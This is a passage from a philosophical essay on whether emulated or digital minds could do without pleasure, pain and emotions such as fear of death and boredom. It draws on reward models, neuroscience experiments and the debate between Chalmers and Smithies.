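The result depends on the process never ending. Suppose the worker can stop altogether and receive nothing afterwards, so stopping is worth 0. Before the shift, the dull task is worth −20, so she stops. After the shift, it is worth 80, so she carries on. To preserve her original choice, designers would also have to add 100 to the value of stopping. They could do this if stopping meant retiring to a virtual beach, where her feelings would be raised too, but not if it meant deletion, because she would no longer feel anything. A shift that left all her other choices the same could therefore still change whether she wanted to continue existing, even if nobody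 changed her fear of death.

Raising every reward by the same amount can also make an agent slow. For example, an agent might lose 1 point per step on a job that takes either 3 steps or 10, with no discounting and no rewards after the job ends. The quick method scores −3 and the slow one −10. With 2 points added per step, they score 3 and 10, so the agent chooses the slow method. The added points no longer favor the slow method if another task begins as soon as the first one ends, with the same bonus at every step.

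### Reward and felt pleasure

None of this shows that the worker would feel better. Reward in the model is a number used to rank policies, and in an unending process, adding the same amount to every reward leaves the ranking unchanged. Zero matters for feelings because it separates suffering from its absence. But an agent with rewards of −2 and −5 behaves exactly like one with rewards of 8 and 5, so their behaviour can't reveal whether either is suffering. A negative reward doesn't have to involve suffering, since a chess program can have a reward of −5 without suffering.

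A programmer who added 10 to a variable might therefore change nothing about how an emulation felt. To carry out Pearce's proposal, engineers would have to find whatever makes her experiences pleasant or unpleasant and change that. Changing only the numbers that guided her decisions could be worse than doing nothing, because she might choose to go on with a life that was still miserable, and her employer could cite that choice as proof that she was content.

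The model supports a narrower claim of Pearce's, that a mind can in principle be guided by differences between outcomes even if none of them counts as bad. It does not show that a mind with feelings can work this way. Pearce accepts that damage signals may have to feel unpleasant to be effective, and that some kinds of judgement or self-examination may depend on unpleasant feelings. If self-examination does depend on them, making an emulation more comfortable might reduce her ability to criticise her own work.

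### Whether pleasure needs a contrast

The psychologist Brock Bastian doubts that anyone could stay happy on a permanently raised scale. In *The Other Side of Happiness* (2018), he points out that people get used to pleasures, and argues that pleasure always depends on a contrast with something less pleasant. For example, a hot tub is delightful at first and then merely warm, and the bather has to get into cold water to enjoy it again.

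The mathematics of learning gives his objection a precise form. Many learning programs adjust themselves according to a prediction error, which is the difference between how well things go and how well the program expected them to go:

d = r + g·V(next) − V(now).

Here V(now) is the program's estimate of the value of its present situation, and V(next) is its estimate for the following one. If engineers add 10 to every reward and g is 0.9, the program's estimate for every situation eventually rises by 100. By then, the change in d is 10 + 0.9 × 100 − 100 = 0. If pleasure depended on things going better than expected, an emulation would enjoy her raised scale only until she got used to it.

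Pearce accepts that human brains adapt in something like this way, and proposes to remove the mechanism responsible. As evidence that happiness can last, he cites people who are cheerful nearly all the time, such as Anders Sandberg, co-author of the roadmap for emulating brains, who claims to have a "ridiculously high hedonic set-point". Pearce also notes that some people are depressed all their lives and suffer terribly without any happiness to compare it with, and that rats will press a lever for days to stimulate the reward centres of their brains, apparently without tiring of it. The rats are his weakest evidence, because an animal can want something badly without enjoying it. The cheerful people are better evidence, but they presumably have bad days too, as everyone does.

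Pearce and Bastian (2020) continue this disagreement in *If It Were Possible to Abolish Suffering, Should We Do It?*, where they debate whether there is an objective line between pleasant and unpleasant experience. Bastian suggests that in a world without pain, low levels of bliss might come to feel uncomfortable. He cites badly wounded soldiers in the Second World War who reported no pain because their injuries meant they could go home. This example shows that circumstances affect whether an injury hurts, but not that agony and feeling nothing differ only by comparison with something else. Pearce's argument depends only on that difference being real.

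Bastian also argues that dulling pain dulls pleasure. He describes two studies in which researchers at Ohio State University gave 167 students either 1,000 milligrams of paracetamol or a placebo, then showed them 40 pictures, from very unpleasant to very pleasant. Those who took paracetamol reacted less strongly to both pleasant and unpleasant pictures, especially the most extreme ones. But when one of the studies asked how much blue the pictures contained, their answers did not differ from the placebo group's. The result is a good reason not to treat an emulation's suffering with a general painkiller. It is less relevant to Pearce's proposal, which would raise feelings rather than flatten them.

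### Whether a fall in pleasure is urgent enough

Bastian's other main objection is that a drop in pleasure would not work as an alarm the way pain does. Sudden pain makes people snatch their hand from a stove, whereas losing some pleasure may only make them less keen to carry on. Everyday experience supports this, since people whose bath has turned lukewarm get out without hurrying.

Pearce replies that the contrasts can be as large as anyone likes. In the model, a fall from 90 to 10 matters as much as a fall from 0 to −80. But the size of the gaps matters once feelings also fluctuate for other reasons. If engineers shrank the scale to a tenth of its range, the gap of 3 between the worker's two tasks would become 0.3, and a passing mood change of 1 point could easily hide it. A mind with a high but very narrow range of feelings might be slow to notice that something was wrong.

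Bastian is probably right about the brains people have now. Fear and pain set off rapid bodily responses, and he points out that engineers would have to connect those responses to changes in pleasure instead. For an emulation, they could also handle the alarm separately, with a program that interrupts whatever she is doing and shows her the fault without hurting her. Asymbolia suggests that the interruption would be useless if she didn't care what happened next, so she would also need a large drop in pleasure or some other reason to act.

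Raising people's mood can also damage their judgement. In mania, people often feel wonderful and take reckless risks. Pearce argues that the people he envisions would still respond to bad news, unlike somebody in constant euphoria, but he admits that engineers might have to correct new biases. An emulation whose scale had just been raised would be wise to let somebody else review her decisions for a while.

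### Grief

Grief is a harder case, because many people wouldn't want to be rid of it. If a woman's husband died and she was still happier than anyone alive today, her friends might wonder whether she had loved him.

Pearce first answered this charge of indifference by imagining a friend who has a terrible accident. In his future the friend wouldn't suffer, though she might be less happy than before, and those who loved her would work harder than anyone could now to restore her to full happiness. This answer works when something can be done, but nobody can bring back a husband who has died.

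In the BLTC talk, Pearce admits that if he fell under a bus, he would want his friends to be less happy, since otherwise he could hardly think of them as friends. But he wouldn't want them to suffer, and he thinks a reduction in their well-being is the most he could properly ask for. On this view, the widow's happiness might fall from 90 to 20 and stay there for months. She could think about her husband constantly, turn down invitations and find that music no longer moved her as it used to.

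Some critics will say that this still isn't grief. They think the death of somebody we love is bad, not merely less good, and that anyone who properly understands this will feel bad. Pearce doubts that feelings need this kind of justification, and compares happiness with seeing red, which nobody has to justify. He is more persuasive when he asks why anyone would want the people they love to suffer. A husband might want his widow to miss him, remember him and find the house too quiet. It is less clear that he would want her to be in pain if she could do all this without it.

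## Deciding and wanting without emotion

A more drastic edit than Pearce's would remove pleasure, displeasure and emotion, turning an emulation into something close to Chalmers's philosophical Vulcan. Such a mind might make poor decisions, because emotion helps people decide, or no decisions at all, because it would not want anything.

### Emotion as an interruption

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, explained emotion in terms that fit computers as well as brains. *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (Simon, 1967) describes the nervous system as a processor that does one thing at a time but has to serve a creature with many needs, in a world with unpredictable threats and opportunities.

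Such a creature could stop at intervals and check each need in turn, but this would take up much of its time. Suppose an emulation has 20 things to watch, from her server contract to her daughter's messages, and each check takes 3 seconds, so a full round takes 60 seconds. To notice any trouble within two minutes, she has to start a new round every two minutes, which takes half her time, and a one-minute limit would take all of it.

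Simon proposed instead an interruption mechanism that monitors for urgent needs while a person works and interrupts her when it detects one. For example, a cyclist planning dinner sees a car door swing open and stops thinking about dinner without first deciding to. Simon thought such a mechanism would have the properties that people usually ascribe to emotion. He paired it with ways of ending a goal, so that no single goal could occupy the processor forever. A person drops a goal when she reaches it, does well enough, runs out of time, or runs out of things to try.

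A digital person would need something similar as long as her attention was limited, though perhaps less often than people do. Her hardware could monitor for hundreds of faults at once, and she could make a short-lived copy of herself to deal with an interruption while she kept working. But a copy would not help much in a quarrel with her husband, who would expect to talk to her. Something would also have to decide which interruptions needed a copy.

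Simon's account explains why a busy mind needs something to interrupt it, as fear does, but not why the interruption has to feel bad. Ordinary computers interrupt one program to run another many times a second, presumably without feeling anything.

### Sloman's prediction

Aaron Sloman, a philosopher who worked on artificial intelligence, and Monica Croucher argued in *Why Robots Will Have Emotions* (1981) that designers could not keep emotions out of an intelligent robot. A robot with many motives in a changing world will keep generating new ones while it is busy. Considering each one properly would use up the attention it needs for its current task, so it must have a filter that lets through only those that seem urgent. The filter has to judge urgency quickly and on little information, so it will sometimes be wrong. A worry may then keep interrupting the robot long after it has concluded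 that nothing can be done.

Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) place Simon and Sloman among the theorists who treat emotions as disturbances that accompany interruptions and conflicts between goals. In Sloman's version, nobody has to design the disturbance. An overloaded computer can spend nearly all its time switching between jobs instead of doing them, even though it has no component designed to cause this.

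Ian Wright, Sloman and Luc Beaudoin applied this idea to grief in 1996. A bereaved man has years of habits, plans and expectations that involve his wife, and these keep producing thoughts of her that he can't put aside. According to *More about the significance of mental perturbance*, their work showed, in fairly clear and potentially testable terms, what sort of information-processing system a mind must be to grieve.

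Sloman argues convincingly that a digital person who cared about several things and had one stream of attention would sometimes be unable to concentrate. Better engineering could make this rarer, but a filter that has to judge interruptions without fully considering them will always make some mistakes. The argument is less convincing about emotion as most people understand it. A robot that can't stop returning to an insoluble scheduling problem resembles a grieving widower in lacking control of its attention, but it may not be sad.

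Part of the difficulty is the word "emotion", which Minsky (2005), in *The Emotion Machine*, calls a suitcase-word because people use it for so many different states. He suggests seeing these states as different ways to think. Anger, for example, makes innocent gestures look like threats and leads people to confront danger, while fear makes them retreat from it.

A digital person might have such modes without the feelings. During an attack on her server, software could switch her to quick, cautious habits of thought and switch her back afterwards. She would have some of the benefits of fear but also one of its drawbacks, since she might mistake a friend's message for part of the attack.

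Minsky also describes how a designer might meet an artificial animal's needs without any of this, by building a separate "instinct-machine" for each need out of rules such as "if you are too cold, turn on a heater". But he thinks no such collection of rules could support even an infant's thoughts and feelings. A mind with human-level thought would have to handle situations nobody had written a rule for, so it would need some other way to tell good options from bad.

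### Patients who decide badly

The best-known evidence that people need emotion to make decisions comes from patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes. The neurologist Antonio Damasio found that some of these patients kept their intelligence, memory and language but showed little emotion and made disastrous decisions about money, work and relationships.

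In *Descartes' Error*, Damasio describes a patient who drove to the hospital over an icy road. Other drivers panicked, braked and skidded, but he stayed calm and drove through safely. The next day, Damasio offered him two dates for his next appointment, and the patient spent nearly half an hour listing reasons for and against each. When Damasio finally suggested the second date, the patient accepted at once.

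Damasio explained the patients' difficulty by proposing that experience attaches bodily feelings, such as a tightening stomach, to people's options, and that these "somatic markers" let people discard bad options before they start to reason. To study the difficulty in the laboratory, Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues introduced a card game in 1994, now called the Iowa gambling task.

Players start with $2,000 in play money and turn over cards from four decks, one card at a time. They don't know that the game will end after 100 cards. Every card in decks A and B pays $100, and every card in decks C and D pays $50, but some cards also carry a fine. For every ten cards, the fines add up to $1,250 in deck A or B and $250 in deck C or D. The average result per card is therefore

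A or B: (10 × 100 − 1,250)/10 = −$25

C or D: (10 × 50 − 250)/10 = +$25.

At these averages, a player who took all 100 cards from A and B would lose $2,500, more than her whole stake, while one who took them all from C and D would win $2,500.

Healthy players tried all the decks and gradually moved to C and D, while the patients kept choosing from A and B. In 1997 the same group measured how much the players sweated, and stopped the game at intervals to ask what they understood. Before healthy players could explain what was wrong with the bad decks, they had begun to sweat when about to choose from one, and had begun to avoid them. The patients never developed this anticipatory sweating. Three of the six patients eventually worked out which decks were bad but still chose badly.

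Those three patients are the most relevant to a mind without emotion, because their correct belief about the decks did not change what they did. A philosophical Vulcan might have accurate beliefs about everything and be just as bad at acting on them.

### What the card game measures

Later experiments weakened the case that bodily feelings guide good choices. In 2002 Ian Tomb and colleagues changed the decks so that the good ones had the larger wins and fines. Players then sweated more before choosing from the good decks, but still chose them. Sweating may therefore reflect the size of the stakes rather than a sense that a deck is bad. In 2004 Tiago Maia and James McClelland asked players more detailed questions and found that those who chose well usually knew which decks were better. Another group reported that patients whose nerves no longer produced normal bodily responses could still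 play the game well.

Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah identified a problem with the order of the cards. In the original game, the first eight cards in deck B pay $100 each without a fine, and the ninth carries a fine of $1,250. Players learn to like the deck and then have to change their minds. When Fellows and Farah rearranged the cards in 2005 so that the fines came up early, patients with ventromedial damage did as well as healthy people. Their difficulty in the original game may have been in giving up a preference they had already learned.

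A very simple program can do this. Suppose it keeps one number, V, for each deck, and after each card it moves that number a tenth of the way towards the result, r:

V(new) = V + 0.1(r − V).

If V starts at 0, eight wins of $100 from deck B raise it to about 57. The ninth card wins $100 but loses $1,250, a net loss of $1,150, which lowers V to 57 + 0.1(−1,150 − 57), or about −64. Decks C and D pay an average of $25 per card, so a program that mostly chose the deck with the highest V would soon stop choosing deck B.

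The program has a quick valuation of each option, which changes with experience and determines what it does. Damasio thought somatic markers played much the same role, but nobody supposes that this program feels anything. The gambling task is therefore good evidence that knowing the facts is not enough and that a mind also needs some quick valuation, but it is not evidence that the valuation has to be felt.

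However, the program's task is easy because every card comes with a numerical value. The man's two appointments had no such values, and a digital person would face choices like his all day. In humans, feelings may supply the missing values. Carruthers, in *Pleasure and Desire*, holds that pleasure and displeasure play a part in nearly all human decisions, and that the usual account of people acting on their beliefs and desires overlooks this. If he is right, engineers who deleted affect from an emulated person without replacing it might leave her like Damasio's patient, able to discuss the merits of two dates but not to choose one. Someone building a mind from scratch could give it another way to value options.

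### Emotional answers learned from text

A digital mind that inherited no emotions might still pick up something like them from human writing. In 2025 Ziv Ben-Zion and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a standard questionnaire about current anxiety, scored from 20 to 80. The model first scored about 31. After it read accounts of traumatic events, such as accidents and military ambushes, its average score rose to about 68, which would indicate high anxiety in a person. When the researchers followed the accounts with relaxation exercises, the average was about 44.

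GPT-4 did not evolve to escape predators, so training on text was enough to produce this pattern of answers. But the researchers measured only the answers. Human writing often describes people who are anxious after something terrible happens, so one would expect a model trained on it to answer as they do. Based on Simon's account, researchers could run a stricter test by checking whether the supposed anxiety also interrupts the model's work and changes its priorities when nobody is asking how it feels.

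### Wanting and liking

Even a mind with a perfect method for choosing between options has to want something. Experiments on rats show that wanting and enjoyment can occur separately. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge judges a rat's enjoyment of food from its reactions. Rats lick their lips at sugary food, and shake their heads and wipe their mouths at food they seem to find disgusting.

In *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, Smithies describes Berridge's experiments changing the level of dopamine, a chemical messenger, in the rats' brains. With more dopamine, the rats ran faster towards sugary food but licked their lips no more often when they ate it. They could even be eager for food that seemed to disgust them. With too little, they took hardly any interest in food and might starve unless fed, but they still showed the usual signs of pleasure at sugar.

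Berridge calls the pull towards a reward "wanting" and the pleasure of getting it "liking", with inverted commas because his meanings may differ from the ordinary ones. The starving rats could enjoy sugar, but that didn't make them go and get it. If we removed an emulation's cravings and kept her pleasures, she might also fail to seek the things she enjoys.

In *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers cites Berridge's research as evidence that motivation doesn't require affect. He argues that if a creature can sometimes be motivated without affect, it is hard to see why another creature couldn't be motivated without even having the capacity for affect.

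This goes further than the evidence from rats. The rats had grown up with both systems, and their eagerness for food may have depended on having enjoyed it before. If human motivation works that way, an emulation who could no longer feel pleasure might keep her old motives but find it hard to acquire new ones, so she might go on playing the piano but never take up the violin.

### People who stop starting things

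Some people lose the ability to start things for themselves after damage to the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help select and begin actions. Neurologists call this auto-activation deficit. Patients may sit for hours doing nothing and, by their own account, thinking about nothing, without seeming bored or unhappy. If somebody asks them to do a sum or go for a walk, they can often do it normally.

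In 2008, Liane Schmidt and colleagues asked 13 of these patients to squeeze a handgrip. In one task, the patients followed instructions about how hard to squeeze as well as a comparison group with Parkinson's disease. In another, both groups could win money by squeezing harder, and the amount on offer varied. The comparison group squeezed harder for larger amounts, but the patients did not, even though their skin responded to the money in the same way.

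The patients apparently registered that a larger sum was better, but they did not squeeze any harder for it. A digital person would likewise need her evaluations, whether feelings or numbers, to influence her actions. Removing her affect would not necessarily break this connection.

The same patients are also evidence against the idea that judging something worthwhile is enough to make a person do it. A man with this condition might agree that he should shower and still not get up from his chair. A nurse can get him moving by telling him to. A timer could do the same for a digital person, but whoever set it would then decide what she did.

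### The argument that a Vulcan would want nothing

Philosophers have a more general reason to doubt that a mind could want anything without feelings. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. To desire something is, at least in part, to be disposed to feel pleasure or displeasure about it.
2. A philosophical Vulcan cannot feel pleasure or displeasure.
3. So a Vulcan has no desires.
4. Every motive involves a desire.
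5. So a Vulcan has no motives.

Immanuel Kant seems to have believed something like the argument's conclusion that beings without feeling would have no motives. In a lecture that Chalmers quotes, Kant supposed that rational beings without pleasure and displeasure could understand everything but would be moved by none of it, because everything would be the same to them. Vulcans lack affect by definition, so anyone who rejects the argument must deny either that desire requires feeling or that motives require desire.

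Declan Smithies defends the link between desire and feeling. On his theory, a woman wants to visit Lisbon if she is disposed to feel pleasure when she imagines being there, or displeasure when she imagines never going. He bases the theory on imagining a thing rather than getting it because some desires disappear once people know the outcome. His example is Charlotte, who wants to watch an obscure sport again but will lose interest as soon as she is sure whether she will see it. She would take no pleasure in learning that she was about to see it, but for now she enjoys imagining it.

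Smithies can also explain why depressed people still want things. Depression may stop a person from feeling pleased when she gets what she wanted without removing her disposition to feel pleased, whereas a Vulcan has no such disposition.

His theory also explains how people know what they want. A man wondering whether he would like another glass of wine only has to imagine drinking it and notice whether the idea pleases him. Smithies argues that if the man's desire were just a tendency to act, he might have to work it out from evidence, as his friends do. This supports the theory, but perhaps only a little, because people are often wrong about what they want, and their friends sometimes work it out before they do.

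Smithies nonetheless thinks that a Vulcan could have motives, because he denies that every motive involves a desire. People often do things that they don't want to do. A man may walk a long way in the hot sun for beer without wanting the walk, and someone with a strong sense of duty may keep a promise because she believes it is right, without any pleasure at the thought of keeping it. Smithies accepts that a Vulcan could have motives to act in all the ways that humans do, so his theory gives no reason to expect that an emulation without affect would do nothing.

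### The man who turned on radios

Smithies, in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, argues that a Vulcan would lack reasons for what it did. He uses an example from the philosopher Warren Quinn, who imagined a man disposed to turn on any radio that he sees is off. The man doesn't want to hear anything, takes no pleasure in turning radios on and isn't bothered by silent ones. Quinn thought that this disposition might explain why the man turns on a radio, but that it "does not make the act sensible".

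Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, conclude that the man has no reason to turn on radios, so his disposition to do so isn't a desire. They argue that anyone who desires a thing for its own sake has at least some reason to pursue it. On Smithies's account, the man takes no pleasure in the thought of a radio being on. A Vulcan would take no pleasure in the thought of anything, including its work and its family.

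Smithies finds support in another imaginary case, David Lewis's madman, who feels pain as other people do but reacts to it in unusual ways. Smithies supposes that pain makes this man keep his hand over a flame. It seems natural to say that the man wants the pain to stop, although he acts to prolong it. If so, what he wants depends on how he feels rather than on what he does.

The madman's case is persuasive about someone with feelings, because a man's agony is the best evidence of what he wants. The case is less informative about a being without feelings, whose desires, if it has any, would have to consist in something else.

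### Judging a goal important

Chalmers is inclined to say that Quinn's man does want to turn on radios and even has some reason to, though not an especially good one. His main reply is that a Vulcan need not be much like the man. A Vulcan might work on a vaccine because she judged it important to prevent a disease. She would run an experiment because she expected it to help, and drop it if she learned it wouldn't. Turning on a radio doesn't serve any purpose the man cares about.

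Chalmers calls wants like hers non-affective desires, following Melinda Vadas's 1984 distinction. Affective desires are based on feeling, as when people want a good meal because they will enjoy it. Non-affective desires are based on a judgement that something is valuable. Humans appear to have both, and a Vulcan would have only non-affective desires. On this view, the first step of the argument against Vulcans is false because it holds only for affective desires.

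Smithies answers that a judgement of value can't by itself justify acting. If the Vulcan has no grounds for believing that the vaccine matters, her belief justifies nothing. If she does have grounds, the belief only passes on the justification those grounds provide. In his view, feeling pleased ends this search for grounds, because someone can be pleased about a thing for its own sake and needs no further reason.

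Chalmers points out that a similar argument would undermine beliefs about mathematics. A mathematician can justify a theorem by other theorems and those by axioms, but eventually she has to rely on something she doesn't prove. Philosophers have proposed that some beliefs need no further support, that intuitions can support them, or that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together. Any of these proposals might also work for the belief that disease is bad.

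Chalmers has the stronger argument here. That a vaccine will save lives seems at least as good a reason to work on it as pleasure at the thought of saving them. If Quinn's man began to feel pleasure whenever he pictured a radio being on, he would enjoy his habit more, but turning on the radios in a shop might seem hardly more sensible than before. Shaw (2021), in *Do affective desires provide reasons for action?*, also doubts that affect gets its rational importance from how it feels, and proposes looking at its function instead. A designer could then ask whether something unfelt could perform the same function.

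However, Chalmers's reply depends on the Vulcan having judgements of importance, and those judgements need a source. An emulation would start with hers already formed. She might have come to believe that children's welfare matters during years of loving and worrying about her own children, and she could keep the belief after engineers removed the love and worry. It is harder to predict whether she would keep acting on it in new situations without those feelings.

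A mind built from scratch would get its first judgements from its designers or its training. If designers just stored the sentence "radios should be on" among its values, it would be little better off than Quinn's man. It would resemble the Vulcan working on a vaccine only if it could ask why a goal mattered, compare it with other goals, and sometimes give it up.

### Affect that nobody feels

Smithies and Chalmers both write about conscious pleasure and displeasure. Mogensen (2024) argues in *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness* that affect might also occur without consciousness.

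Mogensen distinguishes two meanings of "want". In 1990 President George H. W. Bush said of a budget compromise with his opponents that he "didn't want to, but felt I had to". In one sense he did want to compromise, since he had a motive for it and did it. Mogensen calls this a behavioural desire. Bush lacked an attitudinal desire, which might involve finding the idea attractive or looking forward to it. Mogensen argues that an attitudinal desire includes a disposition to some positive affective state, such as joy or contentment.

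He then gives reasons to think affect can be unconscious. A driver whose car is out of control may be so busy steering that she doesn't realise how terrified she is until the car stops and she sees how far her nails have dug into the wheel. This is weak evidence, because she may have felt the terror without attending to it. Better evidence comes from experiments in which Berridge and the psychologist Piotr Winkielman showed people happy, neutral or angry faces too briefly for them to notice. The faces didn't change how people said they felt, but they did affect how much of a lemon-lime drink thirsty people poured and drank.

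Critics suggest that the faces caused conscious feelings too slight or brief to report. Mogensen acknowledges the dispute and claims only that unconscious affect should be taken seriously. The effect on drinking was also small compared with the effects of the emotions that guide a human life, and researchers can hardly try to induce unconscious terror or rage.

If Mogensen is right, an emulation who no longer felt joy or misery could still have affect. Engineers might remove the feelings but leave unfelt reactions that drew her towards some things and away from others. She could then have attitudinal desires as well as behavioural ones, although she would never feel the pleasure of satisfying them. Engineers would find it hard to tell whether they had removed only the feelings or all affect. Her reports would be a poor guide, since the people in the drink experiment reported no change.

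If emotion depends on sensing the body, as theories like Seth's hold, she might also have to keep a simulated heartbeat and stomach. But Mogensen allows that such theories may describe only how emotion works in living brains, and that a digital mind could have emotions in some other way.

Without any affect, conscious or unconscious, she would have only behavioural desires, and Mogensen doubts that satisfying those would make her life go better. She could still judge that her daughter's education was important, pay the fees on time and set aside an afternoon for the graduation. But she would not look forward to the ceremony, and if the university cancelled it, she would use the afternoon for something else without feeling disappointed.

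## Fear of death, boredom and social feeling

An emulation who did not want to become a philosophical Vulcan might still want to lose particular feelings, such as dread of death, boredom, or worry about what her colleagues think of her. Like grief and shame, these feelings depend little on her simulated body, and they guard against problems she may still have without a living body.

### Fear of death when there are backups

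Fear of death kept people's ancestors away from cliffs and predators, where one careless moment could kill them. Hanson argued in the magazine Extropy (1994) that backups would make emulations nearly immortal, if they could afford it. If an accident destroyed an emulation's brain and body, somebody could install her latest backup in new ones. If she made a backup every midnight and the accident happened at six in the evening, she would lose 18 hours of memories.

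Her fear would not adjust to this by itself. She might still feel sick at the edge of a virtual cliff, which can't hurt her, and feel nothing about keeping all her backups in one building.

The danger also depends on how fast she runs, a factor that played no part in the evolution of animal fear. Alexander's *Book Review* describes an emulation with savings of $10, in a world where running at normal speed costs $100 a year. She slows to a thousandth of normal speed, which costs 10 cents a year, and 1 per cent interest on her savings covers that indefinitely. About 19 years pass outside for every week she experiences. Suppose each calendar year carries a 0.1 per cent chance of a war or accident that destroys her and all her backups. At normal speed, she has a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving a year of her own life. At a thousandth of that speed, the same year of experience takes 1,000 calendar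 years, and her chance of surviving it is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent, even if she spends it on a virtual beach feeling perfectly safe.

Fear of death would sometimes lead an emulation to make the wrong choice. In the Extropy article, Hanson warned that thieves who stole a single copy of an emulation might make millions more and torture them into working as slaves. He thought some emulations might therefore want physical bodies with skulls that destroyed the brain if anyone broke in. An emulation with such a skull would rather lose a day's memories than be stolen and enslaved, but a strong fear of death might stop her from using it.

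Gauges and backups stored in different places would protect a digital mind better than fear does, provided it still wanted to live. *My attitude towards death* (2022), a personal essay, describes fearing death and loving life as very different feelings. Its author wonders whether someone less scared of death would still try hard to avoid it, and finds two motives that could replace fear: excitement about a very long life and a wish to help the future go well. But the author also worries about not being scared enough of disasters that could threaten humanity.

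This is only one person's introspection, but the distinction is useful. Love of life gives an emulation a reason to look after her backups without making her afraid of virtual cliffs. But it can fail when life is going badly, and fear of death may then keep a person alive until things improve. An emulation who removed the fear would be wise to put a long waiting period on any request to delete herself and all her backups.

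### Whether a deleted copy dies

Hanson expects emulations to be calm about the deletion of short-lived copies. In Alexander's explanation, somebody with a thousand other copies would feel that going to sleep and not waking up was like handing over to another version of herself. Hanson has compared deletion to going to a party and forgetting it afterwards. A guest who drinks too much may remember nothing the next day, and people don't mourn this as a death.

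The comparison overlooks that the guest who wakes up the next morning was at the party, even if she can't remember it. When an employer deletes an emulation's copy at five o'clock, nobody who lived through the copy's afternoon survives. If the copy had decided that afternoon to apologise to her brother, the decision is lost. Hanson's defenders can answer that the guest's midnight decisions are lost too, and that in both cases somebody survives with all the earlier memories. They then have to explain why the guest's unbroken physical existence makes no difference, which is a dispute about personal identity.

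However that dispute turns out, it is more reasonable to be calm about losing a copy who has existed for an hour than one who has existed for decades. Alexander describes a retirement scheme in which thousands of copies pool their savings, and all but one, chosen at random, disappear on the day they retire. If 1,000 copies have saved $100 each, the survivor gets $100,000. If another copy's survival is as good as one's own, every copy can be certain of a comfortable old age, but if they are separate people, each has a 99.9 per cent chance of dying that day. By then the copies have different friends and half a lifetime of different memories, so the survivor keeps very little of what the other 999 lose.

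Alexander points out that the calm view's correctness hardly matters for predicting what will happen, since emulations who hold it will volunteer for short-term copying and outcompete those who don't. This is a good reason to expect calm emulations, but not to think they are right. The volunteer also makes her decision before she is copied. Later that day, the copy knows that she is the one who will not wake up, and she may feel differently.

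A critical 2016 Econlib review of Hanson's book quotes his claim that even poor emulations need not suffer "sudden unexpected death", and says that he greatly overstates how well they would live. A deletion scheduled for five o'clock is not unexpected. Knowing the time could make it easier to bear, as with a patient who knows when the anaesthetic is coming, or harder, as with a prisoner who knows the date of his execution. An employer could edit the fear of deletion out of short-lived copies. They would then suffer less, but if deletion is death, the edit would also stop the people best placed to object from doing so.

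### The craving to exist

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger thinks that the drive behind the fear of death is itself a cause of suffering. In *Suffering*, Metzinger (2016) calls this drive "existence bias". People will do almost anything to prolong their lives, and they carry on by default when they are unsure, even when it is irrational. He argues that evolution shaped animals to keep going regardless of how it felt. Humans then became able to understand that they would die, which conflicted with their drive to go on living. To control the resulting anxiety, they deny death or seek symbolic immortality, such as by serving a cause that will outlast them. This takes a lot of effort, and the anxiety returns whenever they begin to doubt the cause.

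Metzinger uses a thought experiment to support the claim that people overrate their lives. In it, the afterlife contains no new experiences, only moments from your present life, replayed for ever in random order, and you may choose which moments to include. He and his colleagues tried this on philosophy students in Mainz, whose phones buzzed ten times a day for a week. At each signal, the students decided whether they would keep the moment just before it. They kept an average of 11.8 moments each, or about 31 per cent, so the average student apparently answered only about 38 of the 70 signals. When the researchers left out the afterlife and asked whether the students would like to relive the moment, the figure was just over 28 per cent.

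Metzinger says that these were small pilot studies with an unrepresentative group and that the results do not count as significant. The question is also a poor test of whether a moment was good, since someone may be content on a bus ride and still see no reason to repeat it. Many of the students protested that a life should be judged by its achievements or its best moments. They may have been right, though Metzinger suspects they were explaining away an unwelcome discovery.

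Metzinger is more persuasive about minds that did not evolve. In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), he argues that the craving for existence may not be necessary for higher intelligence, so a rational artificial mind could do without it and the suffering it brings. Buddhist philosophers identified this craving some 2,500 years ago and called it *bhava-tanhā*. Backups would spare a digital person who kept the craving some of this suffering, because she could put off death for much longer than a human can, but not all of it, since no computer will run for ever.

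A mind without the craving for existence might give up its life too easily. In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, a thought experiment he explicitly does not offer as a prediction, Metzinger (2017) says that a fully rational superintelligence would have no difficulty ending its own existence if it saw good reasons to, or merely lacked positive reasons to go on. That second condition would be alarming in an emulated woman, who might be unable to think of a positive reason one day and have several a few days later. Staying alive is also a means to nearly everything else she might want, so if she were halfway through developing a vaccine, she would have a reason to continue even without the craving. There is a good case for reducing her dread of death, but a much weaker one for making her indifferent to it.

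### Boredom as a reason to explore

Metzinger's afterlife would presumably become boring. Boredom stops people repeating themselves and sends them to look for something better, and a short calculation shows why that is worth doing. Suppose a digital person values her usual evening at 6 points. She has never tried pottery, which has a one in four chance of being worth 10 points an evening to her and is otherwise worth 2. On average, her first evening of pottery is worth

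0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4,

so if she thought only about tonight she would never try it. But if she has N evenings, she can try it once and then keep whichever activity is better. From the second evening on, she can expect 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 6 = 7 points. Her total is 4 + 7(N − 1), compared with 6N if she never tries it, so she gains from trying whenever N is greater than 3.

The longer a digital person expects to live, the more she stands to gain by exploring. She therefore still has the problem that boredom solves, perhaps to a greater degree than humans do, but she may not have to feel bored to solve it. Programmers often give learning programs a bonus for choosing options they have rarely tried, and presumably these programs feel nothing. An emulation could follow a similar rule, although somebody would have to define what counts as a new option. A simple definition might count the hundredth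 episode of a detective series as new because it has a different title and victim, even though a bored viewer knows that it is much like the other 99.

### Williams on endless life

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that an endless life would become intolerably tedious. His example was Elina Makropulos, a singer in a play by Karel Čapek who drank an elixir and has been 42 for 300 years. She has become cold and indifferent to everything, and she refuses another dose.

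Williams distinguished desires that are conditional on being alive from categorical desires, which give a person a reason to go on living. A woman may want a comfortable bed tonight only on the assumption that she will be alive, whereas wanting to finish a novel or see her daughter grow up gives her a reason to stay alive. He then posed a dilemma about what would happen to her categorical desires if she lived for ever. If her character stayed the same, everything that could interest a person of that character would eventually have happened to her. If her character kept changing, she might always have something new to care about, but her later life might have nothing to do with the hopes that made her want to live for ever.

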